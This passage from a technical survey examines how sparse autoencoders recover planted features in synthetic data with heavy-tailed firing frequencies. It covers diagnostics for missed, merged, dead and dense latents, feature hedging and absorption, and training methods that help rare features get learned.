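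The samples contain enough information to find nearly all the features, so a shortage of examples alone doesn't explain the poor recovery at high exponents. The method that Choi and colleagues propose, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each sample, was trained on the same pool for the same five passes and had a direction match of at least 0.92 in all 16 settings.

Ordinary SAEs may still need more training to use this information. Five passes in batches of 128 amount to about 39,000 updates, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train for about 195,000, with a learning rate that starts three times as high. At an exponent of 1, the rarest of 3,072 features appears in roughly one batch in four, and the rarest of 12,288 in one batch in 16. In the idealised model of Vafaii and colleagues described earlier, the slowest of 3,072 directions takes at least 55 times as long to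 learn as the fastest with Adam at an exponent of 1, compared with about seven times at an exponent of 0.5. Five passes make undertraining less likely, as Choi and colleagues intended, but only a longer run could rule it out.

Slow learning would mainly affect the decoder directions, and the evidence does suggest that the problem is in the decoder. The table shows the results for TopK with 3,072 features when Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder's activations with optimised ones, as in the earlier ReLU example.

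| Zipf exponent | Coefficient correlation with the encoder | Coefficient correlation with optimised activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Better activations help at every exponent, but they don't reduce the gap between light and heavy tails. Between exponents 0 and 1, the correlation falls by 0.28 with the encoder's activations and by 0.30 with the better ones. The heavy tail therefore lowers the correlation mainly by preventing the SAE from learning the right directions. A poor encoder may still be the original cause, because the decoder learns from the encoder's activations during training. Improving the activations afterwards doesn't change the directions the decoder has learned.

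### Other tests with unequal frequencies

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scaled all firing probabilities in their benchmark together, the ranking of the designs stayed broadly the same. Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction match and F1, and MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction. MP-SAEs were also the only design whose explained variance rose with the firing rates. The exponent stayed at 0.5 throughout, so the ranking might still change with a heavier tail.

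The ranking of SAE designs may change with the generator even if it holds across firing rates. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs had a lower direction match than TopK in all 16 settings, including those with an exponent of 0.5. The two generators differ in several ways that could explain the different ranking, and the feature hierarchy is the most likely one. Matryoshka SAEs encourage the first latents to represent general concepts, which should help when the data contain parent and child features. In the data of Choi and colleagues, features fire independently, so there are no general concepts to find. This difference in ranking is a reason not to rely on a single benchmark when choosing a design for heavy-tailed data.

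O'Neill and colleagues also tested Zipfian data, but their common features are stronger as well as more frequent. The standard version of their equal-rate data is small, with 16 features in eight dimensions and exactly three active in each sample, so every feature fires in about 19 per cent of samples. Even with an exponent of 1, the rarest of 16 features would fire in roughly one sample in 20, more often than almost any feature in the larger experiments. Data this small can be used to test how an encoder handles overlapping directions, but 16 features are too few to form a long tail.

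Korznikov and colleagues compared constant and log-uniform firing probabilities, which is closer to the question, but their SAEs recovered too few of the 3,200 planted features to show how much a heavier tail reduces recovery. Choi and colleagues used almost the same number of features, and TopK scored at least 0.75 at every exponent, so the number of features can't be what made the Korznikov test so hard.

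The simulations described above by Peng and colleagues start at an exponent of 0.8, so they leave out most of the range that Choi and colleagues tested.

### Comparisons that isolate the effect of frequency

Choi and colleagues tuned the SAEs separately for each setting, so results across a row often differ in both the exponent and the tuned hyperparameter. In some cases, the best activation limit or the chosen coefficient happened to be the same at several exponents. Comparisons within these cases are the closest the published data come to a controlled test. The table lists them, along with two that look similar but also change something else.

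| Comparison | Direction match | What changes besides the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 3,072 features, exponent 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.94 to 0.89 | two features become always on |
| TopK, 6,144 features, exponent 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.80 to 0.70 | one feature becomes always on |
| TopK, 9,216 features, exponent 0 to 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.46 | nothing |
| TopK, 12,288 features, exponent 0 to 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.30 | nothing |
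| ReLU, 9,216 features, exponent 0 to 0.5 | 0.78 to 0.51 | nothing |
| TopK, 3,072 features, exponent 0 to 1 | 0.98 to 0.75 | the data's L0 falls from 60 to 49 and six features become always on |
| TopK, equal rates, 3,072 to 12,288 features | 0.98 to 0.18 | the exponent stays at 0, but each feature becomes rarer and the directions more crowded |

The effect of a heavier tail depends on the SAE's design, even when the data are otherwise the same. The third and fifth rows use the same planted features, number of samples and two frequency curves, but the heavier tail doubles TopK's score and lowers the ReLU SAE's by a third.

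In the controlled comparison, between exponents of 0.5 and 0.7, recovery for TopK with fewer features falls by a modest 0.05 to 0.10. It falls much further at an exponent of 1, but some features are then always on and L0 is lower, and the published results can't separate these effects from the rarity of the tail. Repeating the experiment with the frequencies of the most common features flattened, L0 held constant and the rarest quarter of features scored separately would distinguish them.

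## Diagnosing missed, merged, dead and dense cases

A direction match of 0.75 can mean that an SAE has learned about three quarters of the planted features and missed the rest, or that every latent points 41 degrees away from its feature. Adding latents might help in the first case and do nothing in the second. Because the planted features are known, the experimenter can distinguish the two cases by checking each feature individually.

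### A test for each outcome

The diagnosis uses both decoder directions and a removal test that is possible only with synthetic data. In the removal test, we take a few hundred samples in which feature i fires, subtract its contribution c_i d_i from each vector, run the SAE on both versions, and record which latents change. The table combines the results with the evidence from decoder directions.

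| Outcome for feature i | Decoder directions | Removal test and firings |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | no latent is closer to d_i than a random one would be | no latent changes consistently |
| Merged | one latent is clearly similar to d_i and to another planted direction | the same latent changes when either feature is removed |
| Split | several latents point close to d_i | each changes on a different part of the samples |
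| Duplicated | several latents point close to d_i | they change on the same samples |
| Poorly detected | one latent points close to d_i | the latent changes, but its precision or recall is low |
| Diffuse | many latents are moderately similar to d_i, none is close | many latents change a little |

Published cut-offs for a "close" match differ. Vafaii and colleagues count a feature as covered if its matched latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8, while Plascencia requires 0.95. An even blend of two orthogonal features has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it fails both cut-offs. But a latent with a similarity of 0.8 to one feature can still have 0.6 to another, and a latent with 0.95 can still have 0.31. A merged latent can therefore pass as a match unless the experimenter also records its second-highest similarity.

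The last row of the table is necessary because failed SAEs often fit none of the other rows. In the 200 runs of Plascencia, only 215 of 51,200 planted features (0.42 per cent) had a match, and 156 runs had no matches. Splitting appeared in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents, and merging appeared in no run. The median feature's best similarity averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. Labelling features only as "recovered", "merged" or "split" would leave nearly all of these features unclassified.

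### One latent and two features

The smallest case in which merging can occur has one latent and two orthogonal planted features, d_1 and d_2, which fire with magnitude 1. The encoder and decoder share the same direction w, and there is no bias. Feature 1 is more common, and P12 is the probability that both features fire in the same sample. The problem is to find how far w should lean from d_1 towards d_2.

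1. Write w = cos t · d_1 + sin t · d_2, where t is the angle from the common feature. For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, w·a is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the activation is w·a.
2. The reconstruction is (w·a) w, and its squared error is ‖a‖² − (w·a)². Minimising the average error therefore means maximising the average of (w·a)².
3. That average is p_1 cos² t + p_2 sin² t + 2 P12 sin t cos t.
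4. Setting its derivative to zero gives (p_1 − p_2) sin 2t = 2 P12 cos 2t, and hence

tan 2t = 2 P12 / (p_1 − p_2).

If magnitudes vary, the mean squared magnitudes E[c_1²] and E[c_2²] replace p_1 and p_2, and E[c_1 c_2] replaces P12.

A decoder bias changes the answer. With a bias, the SAE reconstructs every sample as a point on a straight line, b_dec + f w. The best line passes through the average of the data and follows the direction of greatest variance, whatever encoder computes f. Variances and a covariance therefore replace the raw probabilities:

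tan 2t = 2 (P12 − p_1 p_2) / (p_1(1 − p_1) − p_2(1 − p_2)).

| Firing probabilities | When the features fire together | Best angle without a bias | Best angle with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.01 | by chance | 0.6° | 0° |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | feature 2 fires only alongside feature 1 | 6.3° | 6.3° |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | by chance | 45° | any angle is equally good |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | in half of each feature's firings | 45° | 45° |

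When two features fire at unequal rates, dropping the rare one is therefore usually better than blending it with the common one, unless the two occur together. The earlier comparison between sharing a latent and dropping a feature left out the term with P12, which hardly matters for independent features of unequal frequency. For these, leaning the common feature's latent 0.6 degrees towards the rare feature removes only 0.1 per cent of the error from missing the rare feature. If the rare feature fires only alongside the common one, leaning the latent by 6.3 degrees removes 11 per cent of that error.

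When feature 2 is much rarer than feature 1, the formula with a bias gives a lean, in radians, of approximately the share of samples with feature 1 in which feature 2 also fires, minus the share of samples without feature 1 in which feature 2 fires. A feature that fires once in 2,000 samples can therefore distort the latent of a more common feature only if it is present in a large share of that feature's firings, which requires the more common feature to be fairly rare too. In heavy-tailed data, merging should mostly occur between neighbours in a hierarchy, and unrelated tail features should be missing.

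Features with equal rates are a special case. Without a bias, even slight co-occurrence makes a latent blend the features fully. With a bias, the loss does not determine the latent's direction if the features are independent. Merged latents in equal-rate data are therefore weak evidence that the same SAE would merge features of different frequencies.

### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on almost exactly this problem. They call it hedging when a latent takes up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Their two features are orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions, and feature 1 fires in a quarter of the samples. The table compares their results with the angles that the formula with a bias predicts.

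| Feature 2 fires in samples with / without feature 1 | Predicted lean | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% (independent) | 0° | feature 1 alone |
| 20% / 0% (feature 2 is a child of feature 1) | 14° | a mixture, with a similarity to feature 2 about a quarter of that to feature 1 |
| 20% / 10% (positively correlated) | 13° | a mixture under a weak L1 penalty, feature 1 alone under a strong one |
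| 10% / 20% (negatively correlated) | negative | feature 1 with a negative component of feature 2 |

The tangent of 14 degrees is 0.25, which agrees with the second row. The first row is a stricter test, because the formula without a bias predicts a lean of 32 degrees there. The decoder bias had instead learned feature 2 with a size of 0.2, equal to its firing probability. For negative correlations, the formula gives only the sign, because reaching the calculated angle would require a latent active on every sample, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

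The L1 penalty removed the mixing in only one of the three correlated cases. If the features are positively correlated, a latent for feature 1 with a positive component of feature 2 also fires on some samples with feature 2 alone, and these extra firings increase the penalty. If feature 2 is a child of feature 1, it never fires without feature 1, so the positive component adds no extra firings. A negative component doesn't add any either. A stronger penalty therefore doesn't fix merging within a hierarchy.

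Chanin and colleagues also calculated the loss of a tied latent at every mixture of a parent and its child. When the parent fired alone in 30 per cent of samples and with its child in 10 per cent, the loss was lowest between the two directions, at 17 degrees according to the formula without a bias. Swapping the two percentages in that formula moves the minimum to 40 degrees, close to an even blend.

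Several children together can cause a larger distortion. In one example, similar to the tree in the earlier benchmark example, a parent has four mutually exclusive children that each fire in a quarter of its samples. If all magnitudes are equal and an SAE has a latent for the parent but none for the children, the best direction for that latent is 27 degrees from the parent. Its similarity is 0.89 to the parent and 0.22 to each child. The parent would count as recovered at a cut-off of 0.8 but not at 0.95. A search for a second strong match would probably miss the merge, because the children's similarities are barely above the roughly 0.15 that a random direction has with its nearest planted feature.

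A more sensitive test pools all the planted features that have no latent. For a latent matched to feature i, one can plot the latent's similarity to each of these features against how much more often that feature fires when feature i is active than when it is not. If the latent has absorbed correlated features, the points rise along a line. If the similarities are accidental, they scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.036 in 768 dimensions, however strongly the features are correlated.

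Nobody knows which features an SAE trained on a real model is missing, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by adding latents. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. They measured this change and subtracted the change along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference was far larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most had responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

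The same procedure works on planted data, where the experimenter can confirm that the new latent matches a planted feature and that the old latent has moved closer to its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect hedging in the benchmark, which has four times as many features as the recommended number of latents, and they regard it as part of the problem that a good SAE design should solve. When they strengthened the random correlations between features, explained variance rose and F1 fell for most designs, as expected if latents mix correlated features. The effect was small, probably because the hierarchy already creates much stronger correlations.

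### Faults in the objective and faults in training

Hedging occurs only when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. With one latent per feature, the SAEs in these experiments learned the correlated features correctly. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a theoretical paper from 2026, finds more broadly that the sparse-reconstruction objective itself can favour merged and split directions. Its analysis assumes unlimited data but no particular encoder or optimiser. The central quantity is how much of the still unexplained signal projects onto a direction above a sparsity threshold. Absorption and differences between seeds arise afterwards, because each direction the SAE learns changes the signal left to explain.

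The L1 penalty can determine whether two features are merged or separate at the optimum. If the penalty has coefficient λ and each activation takes its best value, a latent in direction w lowers the loss on a sample a by (w·a − λ/2)² when w·a is above the threshold λ/2, and by nothing otherwise. For two independent features that each fire in 10 per cent of samples, the best direction without a penalty or a bias is the even blend at 45 degrees. If λ/2 is a fifth of the features' magnitude, the best angle drops to about 6 degrees, but at half that penalty the even blend still beats a latent close to one feature. When only one feature fires, its projection onto the blend is 0.71 of its magnitude, and the penalty removes a larger fraction of this than of a full projection.

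The paper concludes that SAEs recover planted features only under structured conditions, one of which is that events with a single dominant feature outweigh the others. In the two-feature example with rates of 0.1 and 0.01, the common feature fires alone 99 times as often as it fires with the rare one if the two are independent, but only nine times as often if the rare feature is its child.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead links dead latents and absorption to spurious optima in which training gets stuck. It proves that, under certain conditions on sparsity and width, the best possible solutions are the correct features. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because each holds under its own assumptions. A better optimiser can escape a spurious optimum, but if the best solution is itself wrong, the loss or the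 width has to change.

Planted features allow a direct test of which account fits a given data set. One can initialize an SAE's decoder at the planted directions of the features it should keep, give it a matching encoder, and train it as usual. If training moves the SAE away from these directions to a lower loss, the planted features are not the best solution under the training objective. If the SAE stays there and has a lower loss than randomly initialized SAEs, the planted features were the better solution and ordinary training failed to find them. The comparison has to use the full training loss, including any penalty, because mixtures often have lower reconstruction error than the planted features.

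### Right directions with poor detection

The event-regimes analysis also distinguishes recovering a direction from recovering its firing pattern, and neither implies the other. Vafaii and colleagues make the same distinction by dividing the planted features into five groups by frequency and plotting both the share of features covered and F1 for each group.

When features form a hierarchy, a latent can have the right decoder direction but detect its feature poorly, or the reverse. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes latents that seem to represent a general concept but fail to fire on some of its instances. For example, a latent for American cities may not fire on New York because New York has its own latent. The parent's latent then has the right decoder direction but low recall. The child's latent fires at the right times, but its decoder direction contains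 both features because it has to reconstruct the parent as well. If parent and child are equally strong and orthogonal, that direction has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so the child counts as unrecovered under both published cut-offs even though the SAE detects it perfectly.

By direction alone, this child's latent looks like a merged one. The firings show the difference:

- An absorbing latent fires only when the child is active, and the parent's own latent misses exactly those samples.
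- A merged latent fires whenever the parent is active, and the child has no latent of its own.

Comparing SAEs of different widths helps confirm the diagnosis, because hedging gets worse in narrower SAEs and absorption gets worse in wider ones. Hedging also changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption lowers the parent's encoder response to the child but leaves the parent's decoder direction intact.

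Weak firings cause poor detection even without a hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the standard deviation of the magnitudes from 0.5 to 10. Greater variation raised the direction match for every design but lowered F1, because strong firings reveal a direction clearly while weak ones are lost in interference from other features. Part of the decline in F1 may come from the scoring. The published definition counts a feature as firing when its coin flip succeeds, even if the magnitude drawn afterwards is negative and becomes zero. With a mean of 4 to 5 and a standard deviation of 10, this happens in about a third of firings, which no detector could find. Counting only firings with a positive magnitude avoids the problem.

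When the coefficient correlation is low, re-optimising the activations with the decoder fixed shows whether the encoder is the cause. For TopK with 9,216 equally common features, Choi and colleagues found that the correlation stayed at 0.048 after re-optimisation, which suggests that the problem is in the decoder.

### Dead latents and the counting window

A latent that never fires in a test sample may be useless, or the sample may be too small. If a latent detects its feature perfectly and the feature fires with probability p, the latent never fires in a sample of n inputs with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np).

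| Firing probability of the feature | Silent in 10,000 samples | Silent in 100,000 | Silent in 1 million | Silent in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.7% | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | almost never |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

A correct latent for a one-in-a-million feature has a 37 per cent chance of never firing in a million samples, and so of being counted as dead. The same problem arises with language models. Templeton and colleagues counted dead latents over 10 million tokens, while the threshold frequency for their largest SAE was roughly one in 12 million. A latent that fired at that rate would have about a 43 per cent chance of never firing in 10 million tokens, so some of the dead latents in that SAE could be correct detectors of very rare concepts.

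In the benchmark, the rarest features fire about 500 times in a million samples. Even if 4,096 features fired at that rate, with 17,000 samples the expected number of correct latents mislabelled as dead would be below one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count dead latents over a million samples, so a latent that never fires in that count is not a working detector of any planted feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK SAEs, and especially Matryoshka SAEs, had more dead latents at the lowest activation limit they tested, an L0 of 15, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. These latents still fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window used to count dead latents. They take this as a sign that the SAEs had settled in poor local optima. MP-SAEs had no dead latents in any setting, and neither did L1 SAEs if the penalty increased gradually at the start of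 training.

The benchmark has no planted features as rare as these occasional firings, so the firings don't suggest that the latents had found rare features. The latents might respond to an unusual coincidence of several features, an exceptionally strong firing, or interference that happens to exceed the threshold. With a larger sample, the experimenter can distinguish these cases by counting how often each planted feature is active when the latent fires. In 20 firings, a feature with p = 0.0005 is unlikely to appear three times by chance, even when the experimenter checks all 16,384 features. If the latent is a true detector, its feature should appear in most of the 20.

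Rare latents in language models call for the same caution. In 2023, an independent replication of Anthropic's early SAE experiments on a one-layer language model found that about 60 per cent of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These formed a group distinct from the more common latents, and 97.5 per cent of them had almost the same encoder direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. On one input, 95 per cent of the group fired together. Their decoder directions had little in common, and removing the whole group reduced the reconstruction score only from 92 to 91 per cent.

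Sixty per cent of the dictionary's latents fired rarely, which in a frequency plot looks like the long tail of a Zipfian distribution. But these latents shared a direction and fired on the same inputs, which different rare features should not do. A second SAE trained with another random seed developed a group with nearly the same shared direction (a similarity of 0.96), so the pattern wasn't an accident of one run. The group's frequencies drifted upwards late in training, which counts against the proposed explanation that these latents were becoming fully dead. Forcing the weights to be orthogonal to the shared direction produced another such group with a different shared direction.

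A low firing rate is not evidence that a latent represents a rare feature. In planted data, the experimenter can check whether the rarely firing latents have distinct encoder directions, whether they fire on different samples, and whether each corresponds to a planted feature. A histogram of firing rates shows none of this, and it can match the planted distribution even if none of these latents corresponds to a planted feature.

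### Dense latents

In heavy-tailed synthetic data, some dense latents (those that fire on a large share of samples) are correct. A planted feature with p = 0.4 should produce a latent that fires on about 40 per cent of samples. Researchers often treat dense latents as training artefacts because SAEs are supposed to be sparse.

The generator determines how many dense latents to expect. The frequency curve inferred above for the benchmark has 15 planted features firing in more than 10 per cent of samples, including three in more than 20 per cent. In the recipe of Choi and colleagues with 3,072 features, no features exceed 10 per cent at equal rates, but about 30 do at an exponent of 0.5 and 69 at an exponent of 1. Finding 69 dense latents would therefore be a clear failure on equal-rate data, even though it is exactly the right number at an exponent of 1.

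A matching count isn't enough, because a dense latent can also mix many features or represent the average activation vector. Four signs help distinguish these cases. For the intervention in the last column, the experimenter replaces the latent's activation with its average value in every sample and measures the reconstruction error again.

| What the latent represents | Decoder direction | Activation | Error after fixing the activation at its average |
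|---|---|---|---|
| One common planted feature | close to one d_i | on and off together with the feature | rises by nearly all of the feature's variance |
| A mixture of features | moderately similar to several | follows several magnitudes | rises |
| The average vector | close to the mean of the data | nearly constant | barely changes |
| An always-on planted feature | close to one d_i | never off, but follows the feature's fluctuations | rises slightly |

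A latent that represents the average activation vector can be identified by its similarities to the planted features. The average vector contains each planted direction in proportion to the feature's firing probability times its mean magnitude. In the benchmark, this vector has a length of about 5, compared with 28 for a typical activation vector, and its similarities to the three most common features are about 0.40, 0.28 and 0.23. A latent with these similarities is acting as a decoder bias, rather than merging three features because they fire together. The same check would show whether the near-duplicate MP-SAE latents discussed in the previous section represent the average vector.

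The decoder bias can also reveal a common planted feature that the SAE has missed. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues point out that the bias acts like a latent for a feature that is always on, so every other feature is in effect its child. It therefore takes up part of every feature that lacks a latent, as in their experiment with independent features. The bias should contain a missed feature's direction with a size of about p_i times the feature's mean magnitude. For a feature with p = 0.3 and a magnitude of 5, this is 1.5, which is easy to see, but for the rarest features it is 0.002, far too small to distinguish from the overlap with other directions.

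Features that clipping has made always-on should be scored separately, using coefficient correlation. A latent that outputs the same positive number on every sample has perfect precision, recall and F1 for such a feature, even though its output carries no information about the feature's value. Coefficient correlation is high only if the latent's output rises and falls with the feature's coefficient.

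Even a good SAE may fail to find the individual directions of features that are always on. Sparsity normally identifies a feature because samples without it show what the rest of the vector looks like, but at an exponent of 1, six features are present in every sample. A TopK SAE that keeps six latents active on every sample can reconstruct the fluctuations of these features equally well with any six directions that span the same space. Projecting each always-on d_i onto the space spanned by the dense latents tests for this. If nearly all of its length remains but no single latent is close to it, the SAE has found the right space but lacks the information to divide it into individual features.

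Evidence from language models also suggests that dense latents are often meaningful. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) identify dense latents that track position in the text, parts of speech or the uncertainty of the model's next prediction, and others that reconstruct the main directions of variation in the data. Many of these latents come in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions and together encode a quantity that can be positive or negative.

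An always-on feature could produce an antipodal pair of latents, even though planted magnitudes are never negative. If the decoder bias accounts for the feature's average strength, the remainder is positive on some samples and negative on others, and one ReLU latent can encode only one sign. Each latent of the pair would then fire on up to about half of the samples. The direction match ignores the sign of the similarity, so it can match either latent to the feature and leaves the other unmatched.

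Sun and Stolfo also tested whether dense latents come from the data or the training. They removed the space spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and new SAEs trained on the rest had far fewer dense latents. With planted data, one can remove the common features from the generator instead. Any dense latents that appear after retraining cannot represent common features, because the data no longer contain any.

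## Training so that rare features are learned

If an SAE has a latent for every planted feature and the data contain hundreds of examples of each, but the SAE still misses a rare feature, then training has failed. The updates for rare features may be too small, the latents that could have learned them may have died, or the latents may fire on the wrong samples. Each published remedy mainly targets one of these causes, and several need far more computation than an ordinary SAE.

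### Why common features learn faster

Suppose a planted feature with direction d fires with probability p and magnitude 1 and overlaps with no other feature. Suppose also that its latent fires exactly when the feature does but has the wrong decoder direction w. Samples without the feature contribute nothing to the gradient, so the average gradient is p(w − d), and plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error w − d by 1 − ηp at every step. If a feature with p = 0.4 needs 1,000 steps, one with p = 0.0005 needs about 800,000. A higher learning rate doesn't solve this, because training becomes unstable for the common features long before the rare ones are learned quickly.

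Vafaii and colleagues extend this argument to many overlapping latents. They fix the activations for one batch, treat each latent as on or off, and update only the decoder W.

1. Let E be the matrix of average products of activations. Its diagonal entries are the firing probabilities ρ_i, and the other entries show how often two latents fire together.
2. The loss has a single minimum W*, and its gradient is (W − W*)E.
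3. Under gradient descent, the error along each eigenvector of E shrinks at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue.
4. The largest eigenvalue is at least ρ_max and the smallest at most ρ_min, so the slowest direction takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long as the fastest.

For a power law, this ratio is the factor of 128 mentioned earlier. Min-max rescaling makes it 800 for the benchmark's stated range of 0.4 to 0.0005. The true ratio is higher still because common features often fire together by chance, which raises the largest eigenvalue. It is above 2,500 for independent features at the benchmark's specified rates.

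Adam narrows the gap because it divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which in a batch of B samples is proportional to √(ρ/B) near the optimum. The average gradient on the direction is proportional to ρ, so dividing makes it proportional to √ρ. The bound therefore falls to its square root, about 28 for the benchmark's range. This calculation assumes that the correct activations are known and that Adam's scaling stays fixed.

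Needing 28 times as many updates as the most common features would not by itself prevent the rarest features from being learned in a full-length run. If the most common features took 2,000 updates, the rarest would take 56,000, and the benchmark recommends training for about 195,000. But 28 is a lower limit, and it assumes that every latent already fires at the right times.

Small batches often contain no examples of a rare feature. A feature with p = 0.0005 is absent from about 60 per cent of batches of 1,024 samples (0.9995 to the power of 1,024). If its latent fires in such a batch, the latent's update comes entirely from other features. Doubling the batch size lowers the share to 36 per cent, but it also halves the number of updates from the same amount of data.

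### Dividing out the frequency

Classical dictionary learning avoids the slow updates by alternating between two steps. It finds sparse activations for the current dictionary and then solves for the dictionary that best fits those activations. For an isolated feature that always fires with magnitude 1, the best direction is the average of the vectors on which its latent fires. Taking the average divides by the number of firings, so p cancels. When latents fire together, the solution is

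W* = ⟨a fᵀ⟩ E⁻¹,

where the angle brackets denote an average over samples, and the inverse of E also removes the contributions of the other latents.

A rare feature then needs no more rounds than a common one, but its direction is less accurate because it is averaged over fewer examples. Choi and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Agarwal and colleagues that such alternating methods can recover both the dictionary and the activations. The proof requires enough observations and a starting dictionary close to the true one. For rare features, getting enough observations is the harder condition to meet, and a random starting dictionary isn't close enough to the true one.

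Vafaii and colleagues built a related correction into their method, BeFOND, which uses natural gradients. A natural gradient limits each step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution of the data, rather than by how far the parameters move. The direction of a rarely active latent affects few samples, so it may move further. The method multiplies the decoder gradient by the inverse of a matrix E_p, which has the same form as E but is computed from the activations the model predicted before it last processed the sample. If E_p equals E, the two cancel, and every decoder error shrinks at the same rate, regardless of the feature's frequency.

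The theorem depends on E matching E_p for joint firings as well as individual ones. If E is within a factor of 1 ± ε of E_p, the slowest error still shrinks at 1 − ε times the intended rate. BeFOND computes activations in several rounds and uses the previous round as the expectation, so the two matrices approach each other as the rounds converge. But in the main benchmark runs, the number of rounds varied randomly between one and ten. With a single round, the expectation is the same learned starting value for every sample, so it cannot reproduce which latents fire together.

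Rare features can also be learned less accurately than common ones, even at the same speed. Each batch pulls a latent towards the direction that fits that batch best, and a batch of 2,048 samples contains on average one firing of a feature with p = 0.0005. At the initial learning rate of 0.02, the learned direction reflects roughly the last 50 batches, which contain about 50 firings of this feature and 20,000 of one with p = 0.2. The learning rate then falls to 0.00001, so the learned direction averages over many more batches and becomes less noisy.

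### Putting dead latents back to use

Correcting for frequency doesn't help a feature whose only available latent has died. The most common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Once an SAE has learned the common features, this error consists largely of features it has missed, so the gradients move dead latents towards those features.

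Resampling, a more abrupt method, periodically replaces each dead latent's decoder direction with one taken from the reconstruction error of a sample. If the error consists of four missing features of equal strength, the new direction has a similarity of about 0.5 to each of them, far above chance.

Vafaii and colleagues tested such measures on the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 latents for 16,384 planted features. They changed three standard designs as follows:

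- **BatchTopK** reserved part of the activation budget so that every latent could fire at least once per batch, for the first 90 per cent of training.
- **JumpReLU** resampled dead latents every 2,500 updates during the first 80 per cent of training.
- **Matryoshka** used the same resampling schedule and a separate auxiliary loss for each of its four nested groups, so that dead latents in a small group could learn from the error at that level.

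All three also lowered the learning rate towards the end and used a different target for the number of active latents. The original scores are averages of three runs, and the modified ones come from single runs.

| Design | L0 | Direction match | F1 | Rare F1 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, original | 35 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 45 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
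| JumpReLU, original | 45 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 40 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, original | 20 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 35 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |

The modified designs kept their ordinary encoders and the Adam optimiser, yet Rare F1 roughly doubled for BatchTopK and Matryoshka and almost quadrupled for JumpReLU. Much of the original failure on rare features therefore did not come from the limits of a one-pass encoder. The auxiliary loss was not enough on its own, because the original BatchTopK and Matryoshka already had one and still did poorly on rare features.

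The comparison doesn't show which change helped most. The original Matryoshka SAE had only 20 active latents per sample for data with about 34 active features, so even with perfect latents it would miss at least 14 of them. Raising its limit to 35 may account for a large part of the improvement. Only a tenth of BatchTopK's latents were dead, yet its Rare F1 was 0.30, so dead latents can't have been its main problem.

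The forced firings may also explain why the modified BatchTopK lags behind the other two designs. With 16,384 latents and batches of 1,024 samples, reserving one activation per latent uses up to 16 of the 45 activations available per sample. It also makes each latent fire at least once every 1,024 samples, about twice as often as the rarest planted features occur. Each of these features is absent from 60 per cent of batches, and in those batches the reserved firing of its latent must be a false positive. A longer interval between forced firings would avoid this.

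Resampling has the opposite risk of resetting a correct latent that rarely fires. The modified Matryoshka SAE counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 100 updates, or about 102,000 samples. By the earlier calculation for dead latents, this window is safe for the benchmark but would often reset a correct latent for a feature that fires once in 100,000 samples. The window should therefore be several times as long as the expected gap between firings of the rarest planted feature.

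### Setting target firing rates

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) control how often each latent fires. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with three active features per sample, held the latents at different firing rates, and measured how many planted features the SAEs recovered. A latent reliably learned a feature if the latent's firing rate was in a band around the feature's frequency f. Up to logarithmic factors, their theory places this band between f and the smaller of √f and D·f, where D is the number of dimensions.

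For a feature with f = 0.0005 in 768 dimensions, the formula gives a band from 0.05 to about 2.2 per cent, so the latent could fire about 45 times too often at first and still find the feature. For a feature that fires in 10 per cent of samples, the upper limit is only about three times its frequency. These figures are extrapolated from the accompanying experiments, in which all planted features were equally common.

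Feature frequencies in a real model are unknown, so Group Bias Adaptation covers a range of them. It divides the latents into ten groups of equal size, with target firing rates that fall from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent, roughly halving from one group to the next. Ordinary training updates the weights but not the encoder biases, which act as firing thresholds. After every 50 updates, the method lowers the bias of each latent that fired more often than its target and raises the bias of each latent that hardly fired. The targets are therefore upper limits, and a latent in the 10 per cent group can still learn a rare feature.

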